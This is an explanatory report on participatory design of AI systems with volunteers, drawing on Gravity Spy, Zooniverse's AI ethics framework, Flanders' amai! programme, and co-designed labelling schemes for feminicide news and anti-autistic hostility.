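# Participatory design of AI systems with volunteer contributors: how it is organised, what it changes in data and models, and whether it helps

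## Volunteers, co-design and the parts of an AI system they can change

Participatory design of AI systems means building them with people outside the development team, who influence how the system works as well as supplying it with data. Many AI systems learn from examples labelled by people, and in fields such as astronomy and ecology, volunteers do much of that labelling. How much influence these volunteers have on the system varies widely, even within one project.

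In Gravity Spy, for example, volunteers classify glitches in data from LIGO, a pair of American detectors that register gravitational waves, the faint ripples that colliding black holes send through space. Glitches are short bursts of noise that can hide or imitate a real signal. On Zooniverse, a website for volunteer research, anyone can compare a picture of a glitch with a field guide of examples and pick a class from a list, such as Whistle, Blip or Koi Fish. LIGO's experts drew up most of the original list. Each classification gives the project another label but doesn't change the list.

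In March 2019 a volunteer with the user name EcceruElme proposed a new class of glitch, "sparrows", for short bursts between 25 and 40 hertz that often repeat. The proposal included a description for the field guide and a link to about 75 examples. Soni, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data*, describe how it became the Crown class, which LIGO's own experts had meanwhile found independently under another name. Other volunteers then sorted glitches using a list of classes that included the one EcceruElme had proposed.

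### Who counts as a volunteer

A volunteer contributor gives data, labels or judgements by choice and for a purpose of their own, such as satisfying their curiosity about black holes. A label is the answer a contributor attaches to an item, such as "Koi Fish" for a glitch or "damaging" for an edit to an encyclopedia article. Citizen science is research in which the public collects or classifies data. Paid crowd work can look the same on screen, but the worker does it for a wage and for someone else's purpose.

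Under the U.S. Code's *Crowdsourcing and citizen science* (2016), federal science agencies may accept participants' services only if nobody pays them for their time. The statute defines participation broadly enough to include formulating research questions and refining a project's design. European practitioners found the question of payment harder. *Delineating the contours of citizen science* (Fraisl, Haklay and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which more than 330 respondents scored short project descriptions from 0 to 100 on how far each project was citizen science. Small payments were among the points of dispute. The resulting guidance accepts them where participants' economic situation makes them appropriate, and states that payment need not turn a participant into staff.

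Pay is also a poor guide to how much influence contributors have. *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of hostility and support in online media, recruited four temporary workers at $15 an hour with help from a staffing agency. They labelled texts for eight weeks and refined the definitions of the concepts with the researchers in group sessions. This gave them more say over what the labels meant than volunteers had in the main phase of *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles in traffic-camera images. Those volunteers checked and adjusted the boxes already drawn around vehicles, added missing ones and deleted false ones.

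Honoraria further blur the line between volunteers and paid workers. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, gave each of their 12 interviewees a $25 gift card for about an hour's interview. That is a higher hourly rate than the hired labellers received, though few people would call it a job. People also move across the line. Hillary Burgess, who coordinated Zooniverse's project on AI ethics, first became keen on the site by taking part in its wildlife projects, according to Zooniverse's *Who's who in the Zoo* (2025). Dan Caselden had little interest in astronomy before becoming an expert at finding undiscovered celestial bodies, as Cooper (2025) reports in *In the Zooniverse, AI can't take the citizen out of citizen science*. Fortson, Crowston and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science*, report that Caselden's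 work supplied the AI model for one search for brown dwarfs, which are hard to detect.

People whose old forum posts end up in a model's training data differ from volunteers because they never chose to contribute. Ajmani and colleagues count them among AI's "secondary stakeholders", who influence AI systems and are affected by them but have no direct relationship with them.

### Co-design and its older relative

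Co-design means designing a system with people outside the development team, who help create the options as well as react to them. It comes from the older tradition of participatory design, and their methods overlap. According to Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, participatory design aims to challenge who holds power, whereas co-design usually lacks that political aim and concentrates on a particular product.

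The politics of participatory design came from the workplace. In the late 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions and researchers began joint projects because they feared that computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces several ideas to these projects. One was mutual learning, which meant that designers had to study how people did their work and workers had to learn what the technology could do. Another was to treat a computer as a tool under a skilled worker's control, whereas the prevailing view treated the worker as a component of a larger system. The researchers expected conflict between managers and employees and did not assume that better design would resolve it.

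The scale of present-day AI makes this tradition hard to apply. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that communities cannot realistically take part in training the largest general-purpose models, some of which cost more than a billion dollars. They see more room for participation in systems adapted from these models for a particular trade or community, where local knowledge can still shape the data and the rules of use.

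### The decisions inside a classifier

Building a classifier, a model that assigns items to categories, starts with someone deciding that the items are worth sorting and that a machine should help. For Gravity Spy this decision was easy, because Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) count more than 1.4 million glitches between 2015 and 2020 in *Gravity Spy*, against roughly a hundred astrophysical events. In other projects the purpose is open to dispute, and contributors could help decide what the system is for or whether to build it at all. They seldom get the chance. Practitioners told Delgado and colleagues that discussions with outsiders often covered how to deploy AI but not whether to deploy it.

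How much volunteers can change the data depends on who collects it. LIGO's software flags moments of excess power and turns only those above a threshold into pictures, so volunteers never see fainter glitches. Volunteers who gather the data themselves can influence what to record, where, and what to leave out. These choices affect the model. Fortson and colleagues observe that citizen science projects cluster in Europe, North America and Australia, and warn that gaps in training data will show up in a model's output. One exception in their collection concerns disease-carrying snails in sub-Saharan Africa, where residents supply the photographs.

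The label scheme, which is the set of categories, definitions and instructions that labellers apply, limits what the model can report. Before the Crown class existed, 12% of the model's confident classifications at LIGO's Louisiana site were None of the Above, and it classified many other glitches as Scattered Light, a related but distinct kind of noise. A contributor can propose adding a category, splitting one, or rewriting a definition that labellers apply inconsistently.

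Several people usually label the same item, and when they disagree, an aggregation rule turns their answers into one. For *SlideAudit* (2025), a dataset of design flaws in presentation slides, three people judged each slide, and a flaw counted as present if at least two selected it. If only one of the three finds the text too faint to read, the dataset records no such flaw. Gravity Spy's software tracks which classes each volunteer tends to confuse, and combines the volunteers' answers with the model's score until the result passes a threshold. Contributors could have views on whether the majority should decide and whose answers should count more.

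Next, the developers settle what the model looks at and what it tries to get right. A feature is a measurable property that the model uses, such as the length of an edit or the number of swear words in it. When developers pick features by name, a contributor can object to one. Gravity Spy's model is a neural network that works out its own features from the pixels, which leaves people to influence the pictures it receives. (It gets each glitch at four time scales, from half a second to four seconds.)

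The objective is the quantity that training maximises or minimises. Gravity Spy's network minimises cross-entropy, the sum of −ln p over the training images, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. An image adds about 0.11 to the total if p is 0.9 and about 2.3 if p is 0.1. Every image has equal weight, so doing badly on a class with forty examples raises the total much less than doing badly on a class with a thousand. Zevin and colleagues list this imbalance among their classifiers' weaknesses. Whether rare classes should count for more is partly a judgement about what matters, and contributors can have a say in it without knowing calculus.

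After training, developers judge the model on a test set, which is data they kept out of the training set. When Soni and colleagues updated Gravity Spy, they held back an eighth of their labelled images as a check. The model trained on the experts' selection gave 98.8% of those images the same label that people had already settled on. Such a score cannot reveal a badly drawn category, because the model and the labels use the same categories. Contributors could supply difficult test cases, or say which mistakes do the most harm.

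Finally, contributors could influence how the data is shared with others, including the delay before release, the licence, or whether release happens only on request. Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework* requires project teams to make their volunteers' classifications public, normally two years after launch, and acknowledges that companies may then use them for other purposes.

### Four modes and four questions

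Taking part in these decisions can mean anything from filling in a questionnaire to running the project. Delgado and colleagues compared nine traditions of participation, from user-centred design to theories of democratic deliberation, and arranged their findings on a scale of four modes: consult, include, collaborate and own.

A team consults people when it collects their preferences but makes the decision itself, for example by surveying its labellers about confusing categories and then rewriting the guide alone. It includes people when it lets them deliberate over options that somebody else has drawn up. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a session in which annotators relabelled sentences together using a fixed scale, a scoring algorithm and an ordering task, all chosen by the researchers. This part of the session fits the include mode.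 The annotators also worked in pairs to design alternative labels, which counts as collaboration because they were producing their own options.

*Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes a clearer case of collaboration. The researchers brought draft categories to a series of annotation workshops and added others that participants proposed. One of these covered the use of the passive voice to excuse the perpetrator, which is common in Spanish-language news about gender-related violence. EcceruElme's proposal was also collaboration, since volunteers wrote the candidate class and LIGO's scientists decided whether to accept it.

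Owning goes further, since contributors also control how decisions get made. In a labelling project they owned, contributors would write the categories, set the rule for changing them and decide whether any model may use the results. Gravity Spy volunteers have nothing close to this control. Delgado and colleagues mention a closer example, collectives of African language-technology researchers who design and evaluate systems for their own communities' needs.

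Besides the modes, there are four questions to ask about participation: why it is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved, and what form it takes. A project can sit at different points on the scale for different questions, as Zooniverse's AI framework did. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) explains why participation was needed: nearly a third of the platform's projects had incorporated machine learning, and volunteers had written in about it. The rules for disclosing and using AI were open to discussion, as was the policy of opening data. Zooniverse sent four surveys to everyone on its mailing list, which drew between 635 and somewhat over 1,400 responses each, and a few volunteers joined experts and staff in four online workshops. The surveys shaped the workshops' agendas, and workshop participants saw the drafts. Zooniverse therefore consulted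 many volunteers and included a few. It left the data policy unchanged, which most respondents to the relevant survey would probably have accepted, since they leaned towards openness when choosing between open and closed data.

Delgado and colleagues present the scale as descriptive and do not argue that every project should hand over ownership. Most of the 80 published projects they reviewed only consulted people. Some critics are harsher about the lower modes and call it "pseudo-participation" when people may only choose among, or comment on, options that others have fixed.

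### Better results, or a right to be heard

The question of why to use participation has two quite different answers. The instrumental answer is that it gives better results, and the normative answer is that people affected by a system are owed a say in it. Many projects use both arguments, so *Power to the People?* (2022) places improving algorithms and empowering communities within the same broad set of practices.

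A "better" AI system can mean one that fits people's needs or one that earns its makers more profit or legitimacy, and these can conflict. Staff at commercial AI laboratories who spoke to researchers for *Going public* (2023) saw participation as good for society and possibly good for business. Some were frustrated that shareholders would probably accept only the business case.

*The Right to AI* (2025) makes a normative case for participation. It starts from the principle that decisions affecting the public should include input from those they affect, and notes that AI systems now shape who gets a loan or a university place. This argument does not depend on whether participation improves results such as accuracy.

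Suppose a team trains two classifiers, one on categories that experts wrote and one on categories that volunteers helped to write, and the two perform equally well on every measure the team cares about. This result would greatly weaken the instrumental case for involving volunteers in that project but leave the normative case unchanged. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) similarly argues that if the value of public transparency lies only in better outcomes, people may reasonably doubt it when evidence of those outcomes is hard to find. Conversely, a large gain in accuracy from involving volunteers would not show that anybody was owed a say, since a well-chosen panel of paid specialists might have produced the same gain.

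Other facts do matter to the normative case, above all whether the participants are the people affected and whether their input could change anything. Gravity Spy's glitch classes, such as Crown, don't determine outcomes like who gets a loan, so any right its volunteers have to shape the list must rest on something else, perhaps the data they produce, which *The Right to AI* treats as a separate ground. Women who live with the violence described in those Spanish-language reports have a more direct claim to a say in how a model processes news about it.

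## How a co-design process is run

Whether contributors can change anything depends on how a team organises their participation. This takes seven steps: recruiting people, preparing them, gathering their views, turning those views into options, deciding, reporting back, and keeping a channel open afterwards. Two programmes illustrate these steps. In 2025 and 2026, Zooniverse consulted its volunteers and wrote rules for AI on its site. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, a government-funded programme called amai! (slang for "oh my!") asked the public to suggest uses for AI and help choose which ones to fund.

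Zooniverse acted because its volunteers complained about machine learning. Drahl reports in *Relaying Public Input on Machine Learning to Researchers* that from late 2023 staff noticed growing unease in emails and on Talk, the site's discussion boards. Some volunteers were mildly concerned, while others could not believe Zooniverse was allowing it. Projects on the site had used machine learning for over a decade, but ChatGPT had made the public more aware of AI, and more humanities projects were adopting it. One of them, The Lives of Literary Characters, used volunteers' work to train a model to identify the characters in a text and what they do.

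A discussion board lets volunteers raise problems that staff haven't thought to ask about. However, staff hear only from people who care enough to post, and they can answer each complaint without settling the general question it raises. Zooniverse had been replying to volunteers one by one, but a grant from the Kavli Foundation, which funds scientific research, paid for a wider discussion.

### Recruiting

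*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 participatory AI projects found their participants. Many projects recruited several groups. Future users of the system took part in 24 projects, people who supplied or labelled data in 23, and people whom the system would make decisions about in only 14. Some teams deliberately left out a group because it was hard to engage or had a less direct relationship with the system. One team, for example, excluded patients when it designed a tool for healthcare workers.

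Projects most often recruited participants through organisations such as charities, universities and workers' groups, which 22 used. Seventeen advertised through media such as mailing lists, bus stop posters and loudspeaker announcements. Ten used personal networks and six used events. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects, and participants started it in five.

Only 17 of the 37 projects Kim and colleagues examined documented how they had recruited every group involved. Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife project on Zooniverse, was one of the 20 that did not. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a project's participants were typical of the people affected or friends of the research team. Kim and colleagues chose the projects for variety, so their figures may not hold for the whole field.

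They also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks. One said a close colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits without securing a collaboration. Another still made cold calls, because relying on existing contacts meant hearing from "the same people with the same interests". Partner organisations can provide trust and local knowledge, but they have their own priorities. Bureaucracy also keeps people out. One interviewee left out a group because the necessary approvals could have added years to the study, and regretted it.

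Zooniverse avoided much of this difficulty because it already had a mailing list for its surveys. According to the project's announcement, *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025), Zooniverse planned to approach a subset of its community for the workshops. Those volunteers would join project leaders, Zooniverse's leadership, and specialists in subjects such as law, ethics and AI. Zooniverse later thanked nearly forty workshop participants by name but did not identify which were volunteers.

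### Preparing people who know little about AI

Amai! aimed at people with no previous interest in or knowledge of AI. Many of the people staff approached felt they knew too little to take part and feared that others would find their ideas silly. Duerinckx, Veeckman and colleagues (2024), in *Co-creating Artificial Intelligence*, found that one-to-one conversations worked best, provided staff started with the person's interests and views about society and discussed the technology later. Games also helped, such as a festival quiz in which visitors moved in front of a camera to show whether they thought an application used AI.

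Such conversations are hard to hold online. The programme's first round, held during the pandemic, reached 389 people through eleven online activities. The second reached 20,191 people through 35 in-person activities, and the number of ideas rose sharply. Over three rounds, amai! collected 988 ideas and its activities reached about 50,000 people, or roughly one idea for every fifty people. This suggests that attracting people is much easier than getting them to contribute.

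Whoever prepares participants also influences what they talk about. Amai!'s main question to the public was "How can AI benefit your daily life?", which assumes that it can. Duerinckx and colleagues acknowledge that people found it hard to come up with ideas and identify risks at the same time, so staff focused on ideas in short encounters and left risks for longer sessions, such as a series of four workshops. There, 118 people discussed "doom" and "boom" scenarios and drew up conditions that AI should meet.

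Zooniverse's first survey showed that its volunteers differed widely in what they knew about AI and how the site's projects used it, and many respondents asked for precise definitions. This makes the survey answers harder to interpret, because a volunteer who objected to "AI" might have been thinking of a chatbot or of a program that removes blank photographs before anyone looks at them.

### Gathering views

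Surveys are a cheap way to hear from many people. Hillary Burgess, the project's coordinator, told Zooniverse's blog that the team used them because the workshops had little room and not everyone wants to attend one. Each of the four surveys came before a workshop on the same theme. The second survey opened on 8 July 2025, and volunteers had ten days to answer it, according to Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Workshop Series* (2025).

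The first survey, on transparency, drew over 1,000 responses. The second, on ethics, drew over 1,400, and Burgess and Blickhan report that respondents' main concern was harm to data quality. They also raised privacy and the environmental cost of AI. Most thought volunteers should never use AI to help with their tasks, or should use it only for very specific ones. The third survey, on how context matters, drew over 1,300 responses, which ranged from excitement about AI to outright mistrust. The fourth, on what happens to data after a project closes, drew fewer than half as many.

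Some survey questions were open-ended, so volunteers could explain their views. According to Burgess, some people were excited that AI could speed up research they cared about but also worried about its energy use, which a yes-or-no question would not have captured. But a survey is little help in predicting what people would conclude after hearing someone disagree with them. Burgess and Blickhan describe their survey as a way to frame the workshop discussions, not as research into volunteers' opinions, and they report broad tendencies without percentages.

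Interviews are better at uncovering reasons. Amai!'s second funding call attracted only nine proposals, so the team later interviewed past applicants and other key people about the process. It then doubled the application period to six months, raised the maximum grant from €75,000 to €125,000, and began giving feedback on early drafts. The next call attracted 33 proposals. Because the team made these changes together, it is unclear which of the applicants' difficulties had mattered most. Interviews also take time and usually cover few people, often ones the interviewer already knows. For example, Kim and colleagues selected their five interviewees partly through their own networks.

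In a workshop, participants can respond to each other and work towards a shared position. In *AI as an Ally*, Höhener describes one at a European citizen science conference in 2026, where about 50 participants drafted principles for using AI. They began with the tensions behind a problem, then agreed on values to guide a decision, turned these into practical guidance and compared the results across groups. Some of their twelve principles would be easy to apply, such as telling participants how a project uses AI. Others, such as "SLOW DOWN", would be hard for a project reviewer to check. The organisers had invited researchers, practitioners, designers and technologists to submit material beforehand, so the discussion started largely from professionals' concerns.

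### Turning views into options

After each Zooniverse workshop, a smaller group turned the discussion into themes and proposed actions. All the workshop's participants could then correct the results or add to them. Once the series was over, Zooniverse's team combined the workshop and survey material into a first draft of the framework. Several of the volunteers' views have a counterpart in the final rules:

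| What volunteers reported | What Zooniverse asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven knowledge of AI and a wish for precise language | Teams prepare answers to five questions about their use of AI | Recommended, ideally with published answers |
| Concern about data quality | Teams explain how they assess and address AI's effects on quality | Recommended |
| Opinions ranging from excitement to mistrust | Teams state on the home page whether they use AI, so that volunteers can choose | Required |
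| Reluctance to let volunteers use AI for tasks | Volunteers avoid outside generative AI tools unless they have explicit permission | Required of volunteers |

The five questions are who, what, when, where and why. A team should know who is responsible for the quality of its data, which AI techniques it uses, and when and where in the research it uses them. It should also be able to say why it needs AI, who benefits, and what the research would look like without it. Burgess and Blickhan trace these questions to the first survey, and the emphasis on choice mainly to the third. The link between the second survey and the rule on data quality is less certain, because any research platform has reason to care about data quality and Zooniverse might have written a similar rule without the survey.

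Teams must also explain on their project's About page exactly how and why they use AI, and disclose any project content they have generated with it. Many other measures are only recommendations. For example, if AI takes over the easy tasks, a team should consider training beginners so they can still join. If volunteers check a machine's transcription of a single word, they should be able to see the whole document. However, Zooniverse now uses the recommendations when it reviews new projects before launch, which blurs the line between recommended and required.

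In its guidance for research teams, Zooniverse encourages existing projects to check their pages but does not require them to make any updates. Many of these projects use machine learning, so a volunteer who wants to avoid AI cannot assume that an older project without a notice is free of it.

Trying out a draft can expose problems that discussion misses. In *Zooniverse Launches Groundbreaking AI Ethics Effort with Kavli Foundation Support*, Trouille described a plan to test the framework on astronomy projects before introducing it across the site. Participants included the teams behind Clump Scout II and Dark Energy Explorers, which rewrote their About pages to follow the draft and helped Zooniverse find gaps and unclear passages. However, a trial like this comes late, after the framework's designers have settled the main approach. Teams willing to test new rules may also find them easier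 to follow than others would.

Amai! developed ideas into concepts in workshops of up to 25 people, open to anyone. Members of the public, charities, AI specialists and policymakers wrote up a problem as a story, explained whom it affected and why it mattered, and then considered which technologies might help. In the first round, the workshops reduced 352 questions and ideas to 17 concepts, which excluded people whose problems were not on the list. In the second round, the team dropped the workshops and let applicants build on any idea, but received even fewer proposals. The third round combined workshops with a free choice of ideas and attracted the most proposals, though larger grants and a longer deadline probably helped.

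### Deciding

Zooniverse kept the final decision on the framework. Its team wrote the text, and its leadership will decide on any changes. The team consulted volunteers through a survey and included some in a workshop, but none had a vote. A volunteer who dislikes how a project applies the framework can only question the team or leave the project.

Amai! gave the public more control over the result. Groups of at least two partners, one with expertise in AI and one in the relevant area of society, turned the public's ideas into proposals. A jury of specialists in AI, citizen science and science communication removed the weaker proposals, and the public then voted on which of the rest to fund. In one case, 16 similar suggestions led to a project that uses drones to monitor litter.

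The number of voters rose from 2,455 in the second round to 8,026 in the third, when more applicants campaigned and a national newspaper promoted the vote. But people tend to vote for whatever their network recommends. To make the vote less of a popularity contest, amai! required each voter to choose three proposals. In the third round it also created a citizen jury of 15 people, who met on two Saturdays to consider the proposals' impact on society. They chose their own criteria, questioned the applicants, scored the proposals and discussed their strengths and weaknesses. The proposal they ranked first received funding.

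A public vote can measure how widely people support a proposal, while a jury has time to examine it. Neither the voters nor the jury could choose a solution without AI, because the funding rules required every project to use it.

### Reporting back and keeping a channel open

Participants need to find out what happened to the views they gave. When Zooniverse opened its second survey in July 2025, it posted an update telling volunteers how many people had answered the first survey and that their answers had influenced the workshop, but not what those answers were. In the launch post 14 months later, the team went through the surveys one by one, described what it had learned, and explained why it had left the open-data policy unchanged. Explaining a refusal lets participants see that the team considered their concern, and lets them challenge its reasons.

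Zooniverse still takes comments by email and on Talk, and its leadership has promised to review the framework every year and publish any changes. Volunteers can also report a project they think is hiding its use of AI. This lets them check whether the rules work in practice, although they depend on Zooniverse to act on their reports.

Keeping a channel open is harder when the organisers have moved on. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said algorithms they had built with non-profits were no longer in use. In some cases the researchers had left for other universities, and in others the non-profit had changed how it collected data, making the algorithm obsolete. Some partners still benefited from the funding, greater credibility with government or better data collection. Amai!'s organisers had similar worries about their funded projects. *From Idea to Impact*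 (Duerinckx, Bers and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of securing further money and of keeping people involved after the first phase.

### Who turns up

People who volunteer to help design a system may differ from those who don't (self-selection). Zooniverse has some 2.8 million registered volunteers, and even the most popular survey drew only about one response for every 2,000 of them. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, but respondents are still a very small share of volunteers. Smaller projects have the same problem. Living with Machines, a historical research project, received 65 responses to a 2022 survey of its volunteers, described in its *Who's who on the Zoo(niverse)?*. By the following May, the project had reached well over 5,000 volunteers.

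Collecting more responses in the same way does not solve this. Suppose that one volunteer in five distrusts AI, and that these volunteers are three times as likely as others to answer a survey about it. Out of 1,400 responses, 600 would come from people who distrust AI. The survey would put distrust at 43% instead of the true 20%, however many people answered. Enthusiasts could skew the result in the other direction. Zooniverse's surveys are therefore good evidence that certain concerns exist, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

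One remedy is to select a balanced group from those who apply, though this works only if enough people from the underrepresented groups apply. Amai! tried this with its citizen jury. Of the 56 applicants, 64% were women, 68% were over 50 and 61% had a higher-education degree. The organisers selected seven men and eight women, but most of the jury was still middle-aged and highly educated. People under 35 and people with only primary education were underrepresented, and Duerinckx and colleagues think this probably affected the jury's deliberations.

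Organisers can instead go through groups that people already belong to. *Crowdsourcing Star-Formation Research and the Power of Participatory Science* (2025) describes an 18-month initiative that introduced Zooniverse projects to religious communities through seminaries, interfaith organisations, and youth and family programmes. The initiative depended on relationships that its leader had spent decades building, so a team without such contacts could not easily copy it. This approach can widen the pool of volunteers, but organisers would still have to invite the newcomers into design decisions.

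Teams can also make it easier to take part by offering flexible times or online sessions, as several projects in Kim and colleagues' collection did. Online participation suits people who live far away, but amai! found that it can put off those who are unsure of themselves. Kim and colleagues recommend that teams also record who refused or never replied. This would show which groups were missing, and people may have refused because they distrust the institution that asked.

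Amai! made its most determined attempt to reach a missing group in 2024, when it began working with adults who have trouble reading and writing. In *Amai! Inclusive AI Education for the Digitally Vulnerable*, Vandermaesen reports that the team first asked the learners' teachers what the learners needed, and found that the teachers also needed to learn the basics of AI. The team had overestimated the learners' digital skills too, and corrected its material after sitting in on classes and trying out lessons. Instead of starting with a definition, the final version had teachers make a deepfake (a realistic fake video) of their own face, which the learners could make say slightly controversial things.

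The programme has since worked with over 100 educators and volunteers who support low-literate adults. These lessons were separate from the public vote and the citizen jury, so they did not on their own give these adults a say in which AI projects received money.

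## How contributors change the label categories

A model cannot learn a distinction that its labels leave out, even with more training data. If an encyclopedia labels edits only as good or bad, a model trained on those labels cannot tell a vandal from a clumsy beginner. Wikipedia's editors therefore record separately whether an edit did damage and whether its author meant well.

Gravity Spy's network has to assign every glitch to one of its existing classes, even a glitch that resembles none of them. For each image, it calculates a raw score s for every class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class c is exp(s_c) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the classes. If there were only two classes, Blip and Scattered Light, with raw scores of 0 and 3, the model would give Scattered Light a probability of 95%. If the glitch looked so unlike either class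 that both scores fell by ten, the probability would still be 95%, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

A catch-all class such as None of the Above gives the model another option, but the examples in it may have little in common for it to learn. Zevin and colleagues report that Gravity Spy's developers removed this class from the model for that reason, although volunteers still use it to flag possible new types.

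### Revising a scheme and relabelling the data

Teams usually find missing distinctions by trying out a draft labelling scheme. Several people label the same small batch, compare their answers and discuss the items they disagree on. They correct careless mistakes, rewrite definitions that people read in different ways, and may add a category for an item that fits nowhere. The group then labels again with the revised scheme, preferably on new items, since people may remember what they agreed about the old ones.

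Later changes to the categories affect more existing labels. Merging two categories is easy at any stage because a program can replace both labels with one. Splitting a category requires someone to recheck every item in it, and adding a category that overlaps several existing ones can require rechecking the whole dataset.

AUTALIC, a dataset of sentences about autism, holds 7,200 judgements, of which 1,023 are "ableist", meaning that the annotator thought the sentence demeaned disabled people. Dividing that label into explicit and implicit ableism would require a second look at those 1,023 judgements. Adding a label for sarcasm would require reviewing all 7,200, which would take nine people another four weeks at the project's original pace. After either change, the team would have to retrain any model that used the old labels.

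This is a reason to involve contributors while the scheme is still a draft. However, people often notice a scheme's problems only after using it for some time.

### News about gender-related violence

Yujia Gao and five co-authors set out to label good and bad practices in news about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. They had in mind a tool that might point out victim-blaming to journalists or help activists hold newspapers to account. *Reimagining Data Work* reports that 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part between December 2024 and October 2025. Many came through Data Against Feminicide, a project in which most of the team had already worked with activists.

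The researchers drafted the categories from local and international journalism guidelines, which contradict each other. Some newsrooms name victims to honour their memory, but Korean media usually withhold names to protect families' privacy. Among some Aboriginal groups in Australia, naming the dead is taboo.

Fifty people joined the first workshop, held online in English, Spanish and Portuguese. After short talks on AI and data labelling, they split into single-language groups of five to ten. Each person read one to three articles, labelled them using the draft scheme and discussed the results with the group. The researchers then searched the transcripts and written feedback for faults in the scheme.

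The researchers made two main changes. They expanded the task to cover images as well as text, because participants had pointed out that photographs also frame a story. They also added participants' own categories, including the one for passive phrasing. Passive phrasing such as "a woman was found dead" leaves out who was responsible, unlike "he killed his wife".

Translation made one example fit the wrong category. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but in Spanish this came across as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. The scheme had a separate category for language that excuses the crime. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a killing, partly because countries document crimes differently.

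The team gave up on a single scheme for every language and held separate workshops in Spanish (31 people, May 2025) and English (14 people, July 2025). Participants could contribute articles from their own regions beforehand, and worked in groups of three to five arranged by country or region.

These smaller groups found gaps that would probably have remained in a general guideline. Participants in the Mexican group discussed an article that repeatedly mentioned a victim's work as an escort, while its term for the suspect changed from "client" to the more respectable "banker". They argued that the scheme needed a category for how reports portray perpetrators, including their jobs and social standing.

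The Caribbean group read a Cuban report that mentioned "several machete blows" and named the poor settlement where the victim lived. One participant had labelled the detail as sensationalism. Others argued that it also portrayed a poor community as violent. The participant came to think that such details should fall under "othering", the category for language that sets people apart as outsiders.

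Participants in the European group wanted a label for excessive detail about the crime itself, since the existing label covered only details about the victim. But one of them had found some of this detail useful, because it showed how the perpetrator had followed and threatened the victim.

English- and Spanish-speaking participants both wanted a category for reports that dwell on the perpetrator and neglect the victim. The English speakers also discussed culturally specific terms such as "honor killing" and "dowry death", while the Spanish speakers wanted reports to follow the legal definitions of feminicide in Latin America.

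Gao and colleagues sought what they call a "tactical consensus", in which a group negotiates a scheme that is consistent enough for building technology in one context. Members must be able to apply each category in the same way for this purpose, but they do not have to believe it is right everywhere. The team preferred this to majority voting, which would have let the largest group impose its reading on the rest.

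The approach worked better in Spanish than in English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America and shared much history and culture. The English group included people from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most of them spoke English as a second language. Their discussions produced many comparisons but fewer working agreements. One Egyptian participant warned that English-language reports in the region tend to be more progressive than Arabic ones, so English articles alone would give a misleading picture.

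Participants in both workshops also shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier. Activists and the editors they criticise might find it much harder to reach a tactical consensus.

Some disagreements remained unresolved even among people with similar aims. A participant in the Caribbean group explained that knowing where a killing happened helps activists map violence, but that naming a poor neighbourhood encourages readers to call everyone there violent. The draft listed the exact location of a crime as an example of irrelevant detail, which fits the concern about stigma better than the activists' need for locations.

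After the workshops, 28 people labelled articles alone for small payments. Each labelled between one and 60 articles, for a total of about 430 labelled copies. They could keep questioning the definitions in a group chat, a weekly video call and a shared board. They also noticed that the dataset had few examples of responsible reporting, and looked for more. Two of them later asked to organise a session on the disagreements in the finished labels.

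When the study came out in 2026, the project had an annotated dataset and revised schemes, but no AI tool for improving news coverage. The team was testing technical approaches on the data and still discussing whether to hold a separate Portuguese workshop. One participant suggested that making the dataset might teach people enough about harmful reporting to make the tool unnecessary.

The process was slow, and Gao and colleagues say that a labelling task organised this way might take months, when a small team could define and outsource it in a week. They do not report whether people applied the revised categories more consistently. The only evidence that the scheme improved is therefore the participants' arguments, which are persuasive for particular gaps, such as the missing category for perpetrators, but do not show how well the whole scheme works.

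### Labelling hostility towards autistic people

Naba Rizvi's 2025 dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, measures agreement between annotators as the categories change. In one study, led by an autistic researcher, six people labelled Twitter and Reddit posts that mentioned autism or contained a related slur. Four of the six were neurodivergent, a broad term that covers autism and conditions such as ADHD, so the study did not rely only on autistic people's judgements.

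The annotators worked through six rounds, with a discussion of their disagreements after each:

| Round | What the annotators did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chose between explicitly ableist, implicitly ableist and not ableist |
| 2 | Could also mark a sentence as unrelated |
| 3 | Separated hostility towards autistic people from other ableism, keeping the explicit and implicit labels |
| 4 | Chose between anti-autistic, not anti-autistic and unrelated |
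| 5 | Answered set questions, from which a hidden formula calculated a score |
| 6 | Compared two sentences and picked the more ableist one |

Rizvi measured agreement with statistics that correct for chance agreement. One of them, Cohen's kappa, is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of items on which two people agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people each call 90% of sentences harmless, they would agree on 82% by chance, so agreeing on 88% would give a kappa of only 0.33.

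Agreement between annotators began at −0.3, worse than chance, and rose to 0.2 in the second round, when they could mark sentences as unrelated. The third round added finer distinctions, which hardly helped. Focusing on autism and dropping the split between explicit and implicit hostility helped more, and agreement eventually reached a moderate level. Rizvi reduced all answers to ableist or not ableist before comparing them, so having fewer labels did not automatically raise the scores.

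The discussions showed that the split between implicit and explicit hostility had caused trouble because annotators judged it by different criteria. Some looked for slurs, while others considered who was speaking or how much harm a sentence might do. For example, some thought that calling autistic people "atypical" was only implicitly hostile because it contains no slur, while others thought it was explicit because it treats everyone else as the norm. The researchers had assumed that the distinction would matter to the annotators, but the annotators preferred a scheme without it.

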